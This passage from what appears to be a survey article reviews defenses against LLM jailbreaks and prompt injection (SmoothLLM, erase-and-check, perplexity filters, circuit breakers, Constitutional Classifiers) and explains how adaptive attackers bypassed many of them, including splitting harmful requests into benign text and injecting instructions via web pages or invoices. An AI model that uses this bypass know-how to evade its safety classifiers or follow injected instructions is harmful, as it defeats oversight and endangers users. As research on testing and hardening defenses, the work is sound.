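can alter the outcome, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and $R$ is ordinary straight-line distance. With $\sigma = 0.5$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and a vote of 99% to 1%, $R$ is about 1.16. On a small image of 3,072 color values, that allows the attacker to move every value by about 5 steps out of 255.

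The guarantee is useful if the attack is a small change and the network can still recognize the picture through the noise. (Smoothing also has a use against poisoned training data, where the noise goes into something else.)

SmoothLLM, from 2023, applies the same idea to prompts. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) describes a setup that makes six copies of the prompt and randomly changes 10% of the characters in each. The model answers all six, and a vote decides whether to treat the prompt as an attack. The method relies on the observation that jailbreaks found by search programs often depend on an exact string of characters and stop working when a few change. A jailbreak in ordinary language doesn't depend on exact characters, because a model can understand it despite typos.

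Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, tested SmoothLLM on six models accessed through a provider's interface, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. SmoothLLM lowered the average success rate of 16 attacks from 26.5% to 22.8%. On five smaller models, it lowered the average for 20 attacks from 37.9% to 30.5%. It was the slowest of the nine defenses compared, at 104 seconds per run.

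The small gain on the first group of models is the net result of two larger effects. In 6.7% of cases, SmoothLLM turned a safe reply into a harmful one, perhaps because scrambling the letters hid words that would have triggered a refusal. The net gain was 3.8 points, so SmoothLLM must have prevented a harmful reply in about 10.5% of cases, or roughly three for every two it caused.

### Erasing tokens

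In 2023, Kumar and colleagues introduced erase-and-check, a text defense with a provable guarantee. It is designed for jailbreaks that consist of a plainly worded harmful request with extra tokens added. The defender erases some tokens, runs the remaining text through a filter that recognizes harmful requests, and repeats this for every combination of tokens the attacker might have added. If the filter flags any version, the system rejects the prompt.

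Suppose the attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. As with adversarial examples, this defines a set of allowed changes, and the correct answer is known for every prompt in the set. The defender checks the full prompt, then removes tokens from the end one at a time, checking each shorter version until 20 tokens are gone. One of these 21 versions is exactly the original request, so if the filter recognizes that request as harmful, no ending within the 20-token limit can get it through.

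The number of checks depends on where the added tokens may go. In a prompt of 100 tokens, a block of up to 20 at an unknown position requires 1,811 checks, while allowing five tokens scattered anywhere requires about 79 million. Each check also adds a chance of flagging something harmless. If errors were independent, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts would reject 19% of harmless prompts after 21 checks. In practice, the errors overlap.

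This is one of the few robustness results that carried over to language models. But it covers only attacks that leave the original request intact, so the proof doesn't apply when someone rewords the request. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues tested the method, so there is little recent evidence on how it performs in practice.

### Filtering out improbable text

Jailbreaks produced by search programs tend to look like gibberish, and gibberish is easy to measure. The perplexity of a text with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ is

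$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the earlier ones. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, proposed rejecting any prompt whose perplexity is too high. They also tried having a model paraphrase each prompt, and splitting its tokens into smaller pieces. They acknowledged side effects: a harmless prompt that fails the filter may get no answer, and a paraphrase may not keep the meaning of the original.

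Researchers had already tried to detect adversarial images by looking for statistical traces of the attack, but Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten such detectors in 2017. The assumption that attacks leave detectable traces is weaker still for text, because many effective jailbreaks are fluent prose.

In Luo and Han's comparison, a perplexity filter reduced attack success by an average of 19% across five representative attacks, about what a filter would score if it stopped one attack completely and did nothing about the other four. The perplexity filter also lowered the quality score of replies to ordinary requests by 8.9%. PromptGuard, a classifier trained to spot attacks, reduced attack success by 54% and lowered quality by 0.8%, though it is about eighty times smaller than the model used to compute perplexity. Defenders who want to screen prompts now have little reason to use perplexity alone.

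Hong and colleagues also list a "perplexity filter" that hardly helped, but it scores the model's replies instead of the user's prompts, so their result is little evidence about the original proposal.

### Working on activations

Two proposals from 2024 moved the defense inside the model. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. In latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues proposed, the program searches for the most damaging change to the activations at some layer in the middle of the network. If $h_\theta$ is the part of the network before that layer and $g_\theta$ the part after it, the developer solves

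$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(g_\theta(h_\theta(x) + \delta),\, y)\right]$$

which is the image formula with the change $\delta$ moved inward. The hope is that very different jailbreaks produce similar disturbances inside the model, so that training against the disturbance covers wordings nobody has thought of. Rando and colleagues object that, as with the other defenses for language models, nobody can state precisely what security this provides. A limit on $\delta$ is not a limit on anything an attacker can type. The large comparisons by Xu and Hong and their colleagues leave this method out too.

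To use circuit breakers, a defense from Zou and colleagues, the developer collects examples of harmful text and trains the model until its activations on that text point in a direction unrelated to the original one. If a jailbreak gets the model to begin a harmful answer, the answer should break down. The developer doesn't have to search for a worst case or anticipate the attack, because the training targets the content the model is about to produce.

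Xu and colleagues measured what share of each attack's previous successes each defense prevented on two small open models. Circuit breakers prevented between 23% and 100%, depending on the attack and the model, and averaged about 74%. The lowest figure was for an attack on Mistral, but circuit breakers prevented 97% of the same attack's successes on Llama. They added no tokens or memory and almost no delay. However, the 13 attacks were general-purpose, and attacks designed specifically against circuit breakers have been more successful.

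In the same tests, a detector that reads the model's activations did better than training that changes them. The detector, Hidden State Guard, checks the activations after the model has processed the prompt and blocks suspicious prompts before the model starts to answer. For 11 of the 13 attacks, it stopped at least 96% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. It stopped fewer than half for the other two, one of which spreads the request over a conversation, while the other uses languages with less safety training.

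Shah and colleagues' preferred method is the clearest case of an idea from image defenses working on jailbreaks. A robust image classifier gives the same answer to a picture and to its altered copy. Their method trains a language model for similar consistency in its activations. At the last few tokens of the prompt, the activations for a disguised harmful request should match those for the plain version. These tokens are the formatting markers just before the reply, so they are identical in both prompts. If the model already refuses the plain request, it learns to refuse the disguised one as well. A jailbreak has no original input with a known answer, but a developer can supply one by writing both a plain and a disguised version of the request.

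This method reduced attack success to 4% or less on four of the five models in static tests. The model trained to attack each target succeeded nearly every time against undefended models and almost never against three of the defended ones. The defended models scored a few points lower than the undefended ones on a general knowledge test. Shah and colleagues could also switch the refusals off by subtracting a single direction from the activations, so the protection would not hold against someone who can edit the model.

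### Checking what comes out

All the defenses described so far try to make the model or its reading of the prompt more robust. Treating jailbreaks as a separate problem allowed another defense, filtering the chatbot's replies. Some content should never appear in a reply, whatever the prompt, so a filter can block it even if the prompt fools the model. This defense makes no sense for an image classifier, which has no forbidden outputs.

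Blocking jailbreaks is easier than keeping the model useful while doing so. The crudest check, an output filter tested by Hong and colleagues, looks for signs of a refusal and for phrases on a forbidden list. It reduced average attack success from 26.5% to 2.7%, a drop about six times as large as SmoothLLM's. But it also lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions by more than 60 percentage points, from 89%.

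Trained classifiers make better filters. In Luo and Han's tests, individual output classifiers reduced attack success by 16% to 71% and lowered reply quality by 4% to 8%. Combining four of them reduced attack success by 88%. Rewriting a bad reply works less well than blocking it. Aligner, the rewriting defense that Xu and colleagues tested, reduced attack success by anywhere from 0% to 99% and added about 30 seconds of delay.

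### Constitutional Classifiers

The most thoroughly tested output filter is Anthropic's, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Its developers start from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining school chemistry and forbids helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes thousands of example requests and replies for each category. The developers translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples to add variety. They also include large collections of harmless text so that the classifiers don't flag too much harmless content.

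They train two classifiers on this material. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the reply as the model writes it, and after each token estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, no submission got at least half the normal level of detail on all ten test questions. One apparent success exploited a programming error that let some text through after the classifier had triggered. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

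A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, but the human attackers had never tested it. The 2025 results therefore show that one system withstood human attackers and a different one was practical to use.

Some of the older methods became useful again when developers began checking outputs with classifiers. Such a classifier labels each exchange harmful or harmless, and the developers know the right label for most of its training examples. A disguised version of a harmful request is still harmful, so they can generate any number of attacks and label them correctly, as Madry and colleagues could with images. Adversarial training works here because the classifier has a defined task. For the same reason, someone who alters a harmful exchange until the classifier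 passes it has made an adversarial example in the original sense. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated attack on such classifiers. In a preliminary analysis, Anthropic suggests remedies such as training on successful attacks and switching randomly between two classifiers.

### How the classifiers changed

Anthropic's later testing found two weaknesses in the 2025 design, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Attackers could get past the classifier reading prompts by scattering a harmful request through a longer harmless text. They could also get past the classifier reading replies by having the model answer in disguised terms, because some of those replies made sense only alongside the prompt. Both methods made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from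 74% to 32% under one attack of this kind and 49% under another. The gap between those two scores worried the developers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

The developers fixed this with a classifier that reads the prompt and the reply together. That took more compute, so they put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it to pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the protected model computes anyway. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then combines both scores.

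| System | Running cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheaper classifier first | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A serious breach is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the usual detail. The rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 cases, respectively. The bounties, questions and protected models also changed between tests. The fall in cost is therefore much better established than any ranking of the last three systems by security.

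In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version, nobody found a universal jailbreak. Nobody found one during the bounty program for the version whose first classifier used less compute, either, but experts outside that program did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The failure to find one in testing therefore doesn't rule one out for the final version. Anthropic also ran these tests on its own product, although outside groups, including the UK's AI Security Institute, attacked various versions.

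### Whether forbidden content is any easier to define

An output check requires deciding what is forbidden, which is hard when an attacker splits a harmful question into harmless-looking parts. Some people attacking Anthropic's prototype tried this, but the most successful submissions mainly reworded the questions to seem harmless or produced very long answers that scored points through volume. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these attackers were beating the grading system more than the defense.

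That may be right, but it assumes that someone can tell a harmless answer from a harmful one. Sharma and colleagues concede that they had trouble separating general knowledge from usable instructions in their grading. If the grading can't reliably separate the two, it is hard to say that the classifier did.

Anthropic responds by setting a narrower goal than preventing all harmful output. Its constitution covers a few kinds of weapons, and the system is meant to stop non-experts who need detailed, reliable help with many steps. Splitting a project into innocent questions takes some of the expertise that these users lack. Sharma and colleagues show the effect of needing many steps with a simple model. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting one at all ten steps is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. They offer this only as an illustration, since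 real steps are not independent or equally hard.

So the rule "never output this" is workable where a company is willing to list what it forbids and accept some mistakes in borderline cases. It becomes vague again when "this" means anything harmful. The rule also covers only text. Hong and colleagues point out that checking a reply can't undo an action the model has already taken with a tool, so an output filter on the email assistant would be too late if the assistant had already sent the file.

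### Training or classifiers

It is hard to say which approach now works better, because they have mostly been tested against different attackers. Shah and colleagues tested their training on small open models against an attacking model, while Anthropic tested its classifiers on its own much larger models against people. Luo and Han left out defenses that require training the protected model.

Sharma and colleagues made the most direct comparison by replaying a sample of prompts from the attacks on the prototype. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% of the time on one with ordinary safety training. Adding the classifier that reads prompts reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding the one that reads replies reduced it to 0.5%. The attackers had written these prompts to beat the classifiers, so the sample was, if anything, unfavorable to the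 classifiers. But ordinary safety training in early 2025 was weaker than the best methods of 2026, and the comparison doesn't show how well Shah and colleagues' method would have worked.

On present evidence, classifiers have a stronger record than training at protecting large deployed models. Training adds almost no computation when the model runs, and a developer can use both. Luo and Han found that using two classifiers on the prompt and two on the reply reduced attack success by 92% on GPT-5.4 mini and 96% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which both already had safety training. The same combination refused 7% to 8% of a set of harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous, none of which the models had refused on their own.

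## Why defenses must be tested against attackers who adapt

A low attack success rate can mean that the defense is strong or that the attack was weak. A static test, which uses a fixed list of attacks, can't distinguish the two because the people who wrote the attacks had never seen the defense. Researchers working on adversarial images learned this between 2017 and 2020, when they retested dozens of published defenses and broke most of them. Many developers of language model defenses then went back to static tests.

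### Detectors that caught the wrong attacks

Early defenses tried to classify adversarial images correctly. When that proved too hard, developers tried to detect such images and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) retested ten of these detectors. Some developers had relied on quick attacks, including one that its inventors never intended as a serious test. Against a stronger attack, six of the ten did much worse than their developers believed, even though the attacker didn't know a detector was in place. None of the ten withstood an attacker who knew about the detector.

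One team retrained a classifier with an extra label for adversarial images. The retrained network caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits that were designed to fool the original network. Carlini and Wagner then used the same attack method against the retrained network and succeeded every time, with an average change to the image only about 10% larger than before. The network missed these attacks because they looked different from the ones it had learned to recognize.

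The most resistant detector ran each image through the network many times, randomly switching off parts of the network, and rejected the image if the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. A developer who stopped there could have honestly reported that the defense resisted an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner worked out why the attack's search was failing, gave it a different quantity to optimize, and succeeded 98% of the time. The defense did force attacks on small color photographs to make changes about five times larger, but people still couldn't see them.

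### Defenses that disabled the search

Automated attacks on images usually follow the gradient, which shows which way to change each color value to fool the network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven of them relied on making the gradient useless. Images that fooled the network still existed, but attacks that followed the gradient could no longer find them.

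Some of these defenses inserted a step such as rounding, which has no usable gradient. Others added randomness, so the gradient changed direction with each calculation, or chained so many computations together that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous. Athalye and colleagues found a workaround for each problem. They got past six of the seven defenses completely and the other partly.

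A defense called thermometer encoding, for example, replaced each color value with a coarse code. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under attack in its developers' tests but only 30% in the new tests. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so adding thermometer encoding had made the network more vulnerable. The developers' own results included a sign that something was wrong, because attack images made for a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, further than an attack with full access to the defended network did. More access should never make an attacker less effective.

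Another team's defense randomly resized and padded images. The team had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack by averaging over the random choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. The two defenses that left the gradient intact both used adversarial training, and the retest did not find lower accuracy than their developers had claimed.

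### Adaptive tests that were too weak

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives advice based on these failures. Developers should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. They may keep a secret, such as a cryptographic key, only if they can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it. They should then try as hard as they can to break their own defense. Random testing is no substitute, because a system that fails on one input in a billion has a better than 99.9% chance of passing a test of a million random inputs.

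The guidelines include a long checklist of common mistakes and several warnings not to follow it mechanically. A defense could pass every item and still be useless, and some of the strongest known defenses did not pass them all.

According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of new defenses tested adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all 13 defenses they chose, although developers had tested nearly all of them adaptively. Those developers had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defense, or built one too complicated to work properly.

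One of the 13 defenses used a separate detector for each kind of object, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand attack. Its developers had designed an attack that tried to fool all the detectors for wrong answers, when fooling one would have been enough. Correcting the attack lowered the defense's accuracy from 30% to 11%. Another team's attack on its own defense pursued four objectives at once, and the team's program left out a standard step. A simpler attack reduced that defense's accuracy to zero without triggering its detector.

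The developers of 12 of the 13 defenses confirmed the results. A successful attack proves that a defense is weak, but an attack may also fail because the tester made a mistake, which is hard to notice when the tester hoped the attack would fail.

### The same mistake with language models

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) retested eight defenses against indirect injection and got past all of them, with success rates above 50%. In a larger study from October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue that jailbreaks and prompt injection are forms of a problem researchers had already studied for a decade, and that testing had since become worse. Some developers tested new defenses against published lists of attack prompts. Others ran general-purpose search programs without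 adapting them to the defense, often with little computing power.

They tested 12 defenses from four families. Some defenses train the model on examples of attacks, and others filter with separate classifiers. Prompting defenses add instructions or markers that remind the model what to obey, and secret-knowledge defenses run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

The team tested jailbreaks with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. It ran most injection tests on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an AI agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings. The attackers were automated search programs, a language model trained to attack, and more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. Not every defense faced every kind of attacker, because the team chose the methods it thought most likely to work.

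Most of the 12 developers originally reported attack success rates near zero. Meta SecAlign's was 2%, and Data Sentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. The table gives the retest results. For AgentDojo defenses that needed a model to protect, the figures are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | Family | Attack | AgentDojo's fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
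| Spotlighting | Prompting | Injection | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Injection | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | Jailbreak | Other benchmark | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Jailbreak | Other benchmark | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Injection | Other benchmark | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | Injection | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Injection | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Injection | 26% | 94% |
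| PIGuard | Filter | Injection | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Injection | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Injection | Other benchmark | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | Injection | 0% | 89% |

Without any defense, the fixed attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro 30% of the time and the adaptive attack 100% of the time. Spotlighting therefore barely changed either success rate. In scenarios where the search succeeded, it needed a median of 14 attempts with Spotlighting and 13 without.

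With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the static test could not distinguish a useless defense from a partly useful one. The fixed attack never succeeded against this model even without a defense, so any defense added to it would have scored perfectly. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time both without a defense and with PromptGuard, but only 47% of the time with Spotlighting.

Of the defenses in the table, PIGuard had the lowest success rate for adaptive attacks, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. Some of its resistance may come from blocking too much.

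Secrecy gave MELON little protection. In a test on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with a description of the defense. The 2019 guidelines warned about this situation, since a published design can't count as a secret.

The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defenses, because StruQ's attacker only had to make a model output a set phrase, while an AgentDojo attacker had to get an agent to carry out a task. Nasr and colleagues also left out defenses in which the agent sets its plan before reading any untrusted text, because injection would fail by design in most of the chosen scenarios. The study shows that adaptive attackers could break many well-known defenses, but not that every kind of defense fails.

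### Why the tools did not carry over

On images, automated search had found attacks far more effectively than any person could, but someone still had to adapt the program to each defense. Tramèr and colleagues insisted on this. They completely broke two defenses against which AutoAttack, the best ready-made attack program of the time, had been only partly successful.

Researchers who turned to language models treated them like image classifiers, although automated search works less well on text. Nasr and colleagues used a gradient-based attack on only one of the 12 defenses they tested, and they generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

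People and an automated search both attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 attempts at each. This comparison favors the people, because there were hundreds of them and the search ran only once per scenario. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

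The contest also shows why average success rates are a poor guide to what the strongest attacker can do. With MELON protecting a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without it, but one success in 250 submissions may be all an attacker needs. For Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the averages suggest that the defense did harm, since 43.7% of submissions succeeded against it and 28.8% succeeded without it. These averages combine submissions from experts, beginners and people who submitted the same thing repeatedly, so they are weak evidence about the worst case.

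The principle of adaptive testing therefore applied to language models, but the tools that had made it easy for image models didn't carry over. Nasr and colleagues say that developers resorted to weak tests partly because good automated attacks didn't exist. At least one developer also knew the image research well, since David Wagner, who helped develop StruQ and Meta SecAlign, had co-written the 2017 and 2018 retests. This makes it harder to argue that developers simply forgot what that research had taught.

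Splitting the categories probably explains why reviewers and readers accepted results from static attacks that they would have questioned in a paper on images. Merging them also did some damage, because anyone who expected an image-style search to work on text could mistake the search's failure for a strong defense.

### Testing since 2025

The developers of the 12 defenses appear to have published no rebuttal. One of StruQ's developers, Chawin Sitawarin, was on the team that broke it.

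Newer defense research often assumes a stronger attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) assumes one who knows every technical detail except secret credentials. Shah and colleagues also trained a prompt-injection attacker against each model they defended.

Benchmarks have also begun to include attackers that adapt. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li let a language model attack other models in 21 scenarios and revise its approach after each reply. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first attempt and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time when the attacker had 15 rounds. Overall scores still hid large differences. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar averages, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and 7% against GPT-5.4.

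A defense can survive adaptive testing. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks that tried to extract stored secrets from nine configurations. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked replies before the user saw them, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Specific secrets are easier to look for than harmful content in general, so this result may not extend to filters for harmful content.

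Other defenses outside the model have had less scrutiny. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes an adaptive test for systems that check an agent's actions, and warns that the field will be repeating its mistake if these systems' good scores also collapse under adaptive attack. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies a similar gap for agents that read web pages as images. One earlier defense for web agents had been tested against adaptive attacks only in text, and another had not been tested against any adaptive attacks designed for it.

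Developers also use adaptive attackers in training. Nasr and colleagues blamed the failure of defenses that rely on training on attack examples that were fixed in advance or too weak, whereas Madry's method for images searched for new attacks throughout training. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a method closer to Madry's, in which OpenAI trained an automated attacker through self-play and then used it to harden GPT-5.6. The attacker had less training on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content and on attacks spread over a conversation, so it may help less against those.

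The most recent results suggest that automated attackers are catching up. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Attacks from the Gray Swan arena, a public contest, now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But that figure comes from replaying attacks that people had already written, so it doesn't show that skilled people would fail if they attacked these models directly.

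Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind had groups of AI agents attack models in 100 scenarios, trying to make each model use a tool for something unrelated to the user's request. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in every scenario. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320. Three open-weight models failed in 99% of scenarios. A tester with only the weaker attacker would have given Argon a perfect score, even though the test was adaptive.

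These rates may overstate the danger to users, because the unrelated actions were mostly harmless and a model might have refused harmful ones. The researchers also switched off Google's protections outside the model. With those protections on, a different attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. No people took part, so the study does not show whether the best automated attackers now outperform the best humans.

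Such tests are hard to repeat. The researchers who broke image defenses published their code, but most developers of adaptive attacks on language models withhold theirs for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one public program they could rerun, and it succeeded in 2 of the 80 scenarios. Anyone releasing a new defense therefore has to build a strong attacker from scratch or rely on a weak one.

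## Whether jailbreaks and prompt injection need separate defenses

Nasr and colleagues could attack jailbreak defenses and injection defenses in one study because adaptive testing works the same way for both. A single defense still may not stop both attacks, since a method that prevents the email assistant's owner from jailbreaking it may do nothing against a stranger's prompt injection.

Part of the confusion arises because the main security standards disagree on whether a jailbreak is a kind of prompt injection. The definition affects what companies buy. Respan (2026), which sells tests for AI agents, notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat guidance from OWASP, a security nonprofit, as a baseline even though it has no legal force. A company that has to show it has dealt with "prompt injection" could buy a jailbreak filter and still be vulnerable to the payroll email.

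### Competing definitions

OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the risks for applications built on language models. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines the term as any prompt that changes a model's behavior or output in unintended ways, which doesn't require an attacker. In one example, a company hides an instruction in a job description to catch AI-written applications, and an honest applicant triggers it by asking a language model to improve a résumé. The definition is wide enough to include jailbreaks, which OWASP calls a form of prompt injection.

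The same OWASP text then recommends different remedies for the two attacks. Developers can reduce prompt injection with safeguards in the system prompt and in how the application handles input, but preventing jailbreaks takes ongoing updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. Different organizations usually do these jobs. For example, the company that builds an email assistant controls its system prompt and input handling, while the model's developer controls the training. A reader who stops at OWASP's definition, which merges the two attacks, will miss that they need different defenses.

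OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August. According to Respan's summary, it now classes jailbreaking as a subset of direct injection in which the attacker wants the model to violate its safety protocols. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that the main advice is to assume the model will eventually obey the wrong instructions and to limit what it can do when that happens. This is good advice against instructions in a stranger's email, but it helps much less with a jailbreak, where the harm is often the text itself, which goes straight to the person who wanted it.

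OWASP's new ranking combined a vote by practitioners with 6,639 recorded incidents. Prompt injection came first overall but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP told Infosecurity Magazine that security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean examples reach public databases. That may be right, but if the count follows OWASP's definition of prompt injection, it includes both jailbreaks and attacks by outsiders, and the total doesn't show which of them is rare.

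Willison objected to this kind of merging in 2024. In his usage, a jailbreak attacks the safety training inside a model, while prompt injection attacks an application that combines its developer's trusted text with untrusted text. A jailbreak often leaves the developer with an embarrassing screenshot, whereas an injection can expose the private data of the application's users. Sander Schulhoff of Learn Prompting later wrote that he had come to agree that the terms should be separate.

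The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has partly moved toward this view. The 2023 edition of its taxonomy put jailbreaks under direct prompt injection. The 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, covers "direct prompting attacks" and indirect prompt injection in separate sections. Its index links misuse, the goal that best fits jailbreaks, to prompt injection in general but not to the indirect kind. The index therefore has no obvious place for an outsider who plants text to make someone else's assistant produce forbidden material. MITRE, a US nonprofit, gives jailbreaks a different number from direct and indirect injection in ATLAS, its catalog of attack techniques, according to the references in OWASP's 2025 text.

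Damianakis and Psounis argue that jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap, but that neither category contains the other. They define a jailbreak as an attack on a model's safety training to get content the model should refuse, and prompt injection as an attack in which the attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. The first definition specifies a goal and a target, while the second specifies a method, so one attack can satisfy both. An attack on a model with no system prompt and no other user's request to override can't be an injection, however the attacker phrases it.

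They also use documents from several AI companies to rank the sources of a model's input by authority. The developer's safety rules come first, followed by the system prompts of the platform and the application, then the user's messages. Retrieved documents, web pages and tool outputs have no authority. A jailbreak targets the developer's safety rules, while an injection makes the model follow lower-ranked text over a system prompt or the user's messages.

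### Five hard cases

The definitions are easiest to compare on cases they might classify differently. The table applies the definitions of Damianakis and Psounis to OWASP's 2026 categories, as Respan describes them. Its last two columns cover questions that matter for choosing a defense.

| Case | OWASP's 2026 category | Damianakis and Psounis | Is the user the attacker? | Is the output forbidden in every context? |
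|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets forbidden material from a model with no system prompt | Jailbreak, and so direct injection | Jailbreak only | Yes | Yes |
| A customer gets a shop's chatbot to recommend a competitor | Direct injection | Injection only | Yes | No |
| A user extracts a confidential system prompt | A separate entry, Hidden Context Exposure | Injection only | Yes | No |
| A web page makes an assistant write forbidden material | Indirect injection | Both | No | Yes |
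| An invoice contains a polite request to pay a different account | Indirect injection | Injection only | No | No |

The labels differ most for the user who attacks a bare model and the web page that requests forbidden material. The last two columns are more useful because the question in each one points to a different defense. One defense checks the assistant's actions against an honest user's request, and the other filters out content that is forbidden in every context.

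Either defense could stop the web page. That attack is probably the least common of these, since an outsider gains little by making a stranger's assistant write something dangerous, except perhaps embarrassing the company that runs it. Only a check against the user's request would stop the invoice, because paying a supplier is ordinary work and nothing in a payment confirmation would trigger a filter for weapons or hate speech.

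Neither defense protects the shop. The customer is the attacker, so the customer's request can't be the standard for what the model should do. Recommending a competitor is fine in most conversations, and the developer couldn't have trained the model on the shop's rule against it because the shop wrote the rule later. The shop needs a model that gives the system prompt priority over customers' messages, or a separate check that applies the shop's rules.

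Keeping passwords and access rules out of the system prompt is a simpler remedy for system prompt extraction, because a company then loses much less when someone reads the prompt. Respan describes OWASP's longstanding advice never to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. The remedy works whether extraction counts as an injection, a jailbreak or something else.

Distinguishing direct from indirect injection is often more useful to a defender than distinguishing injection from jailbreaks, because it shows whether the user can be trusted. The defender still has to check separately whether the output is forbidden.

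### Prompt Guard drops a label

Meta's Prompt Guard is a small classifier that developers use to screen text before a language model reads it. Its designers first put jailbreaks and prompt injection in separate categories and then merged them, so both choices can be compared in one product.

The 2024 version classified text as benign, injection or jailbreak. Injection meant text containing out-of-place commands to a language model, and jailbreak meant an explicit attempt to override the model's instructions or safety training. Developers could check web pages and emails for both, but check the user's messages only for jailbreaks, because users are supposed to give commands.

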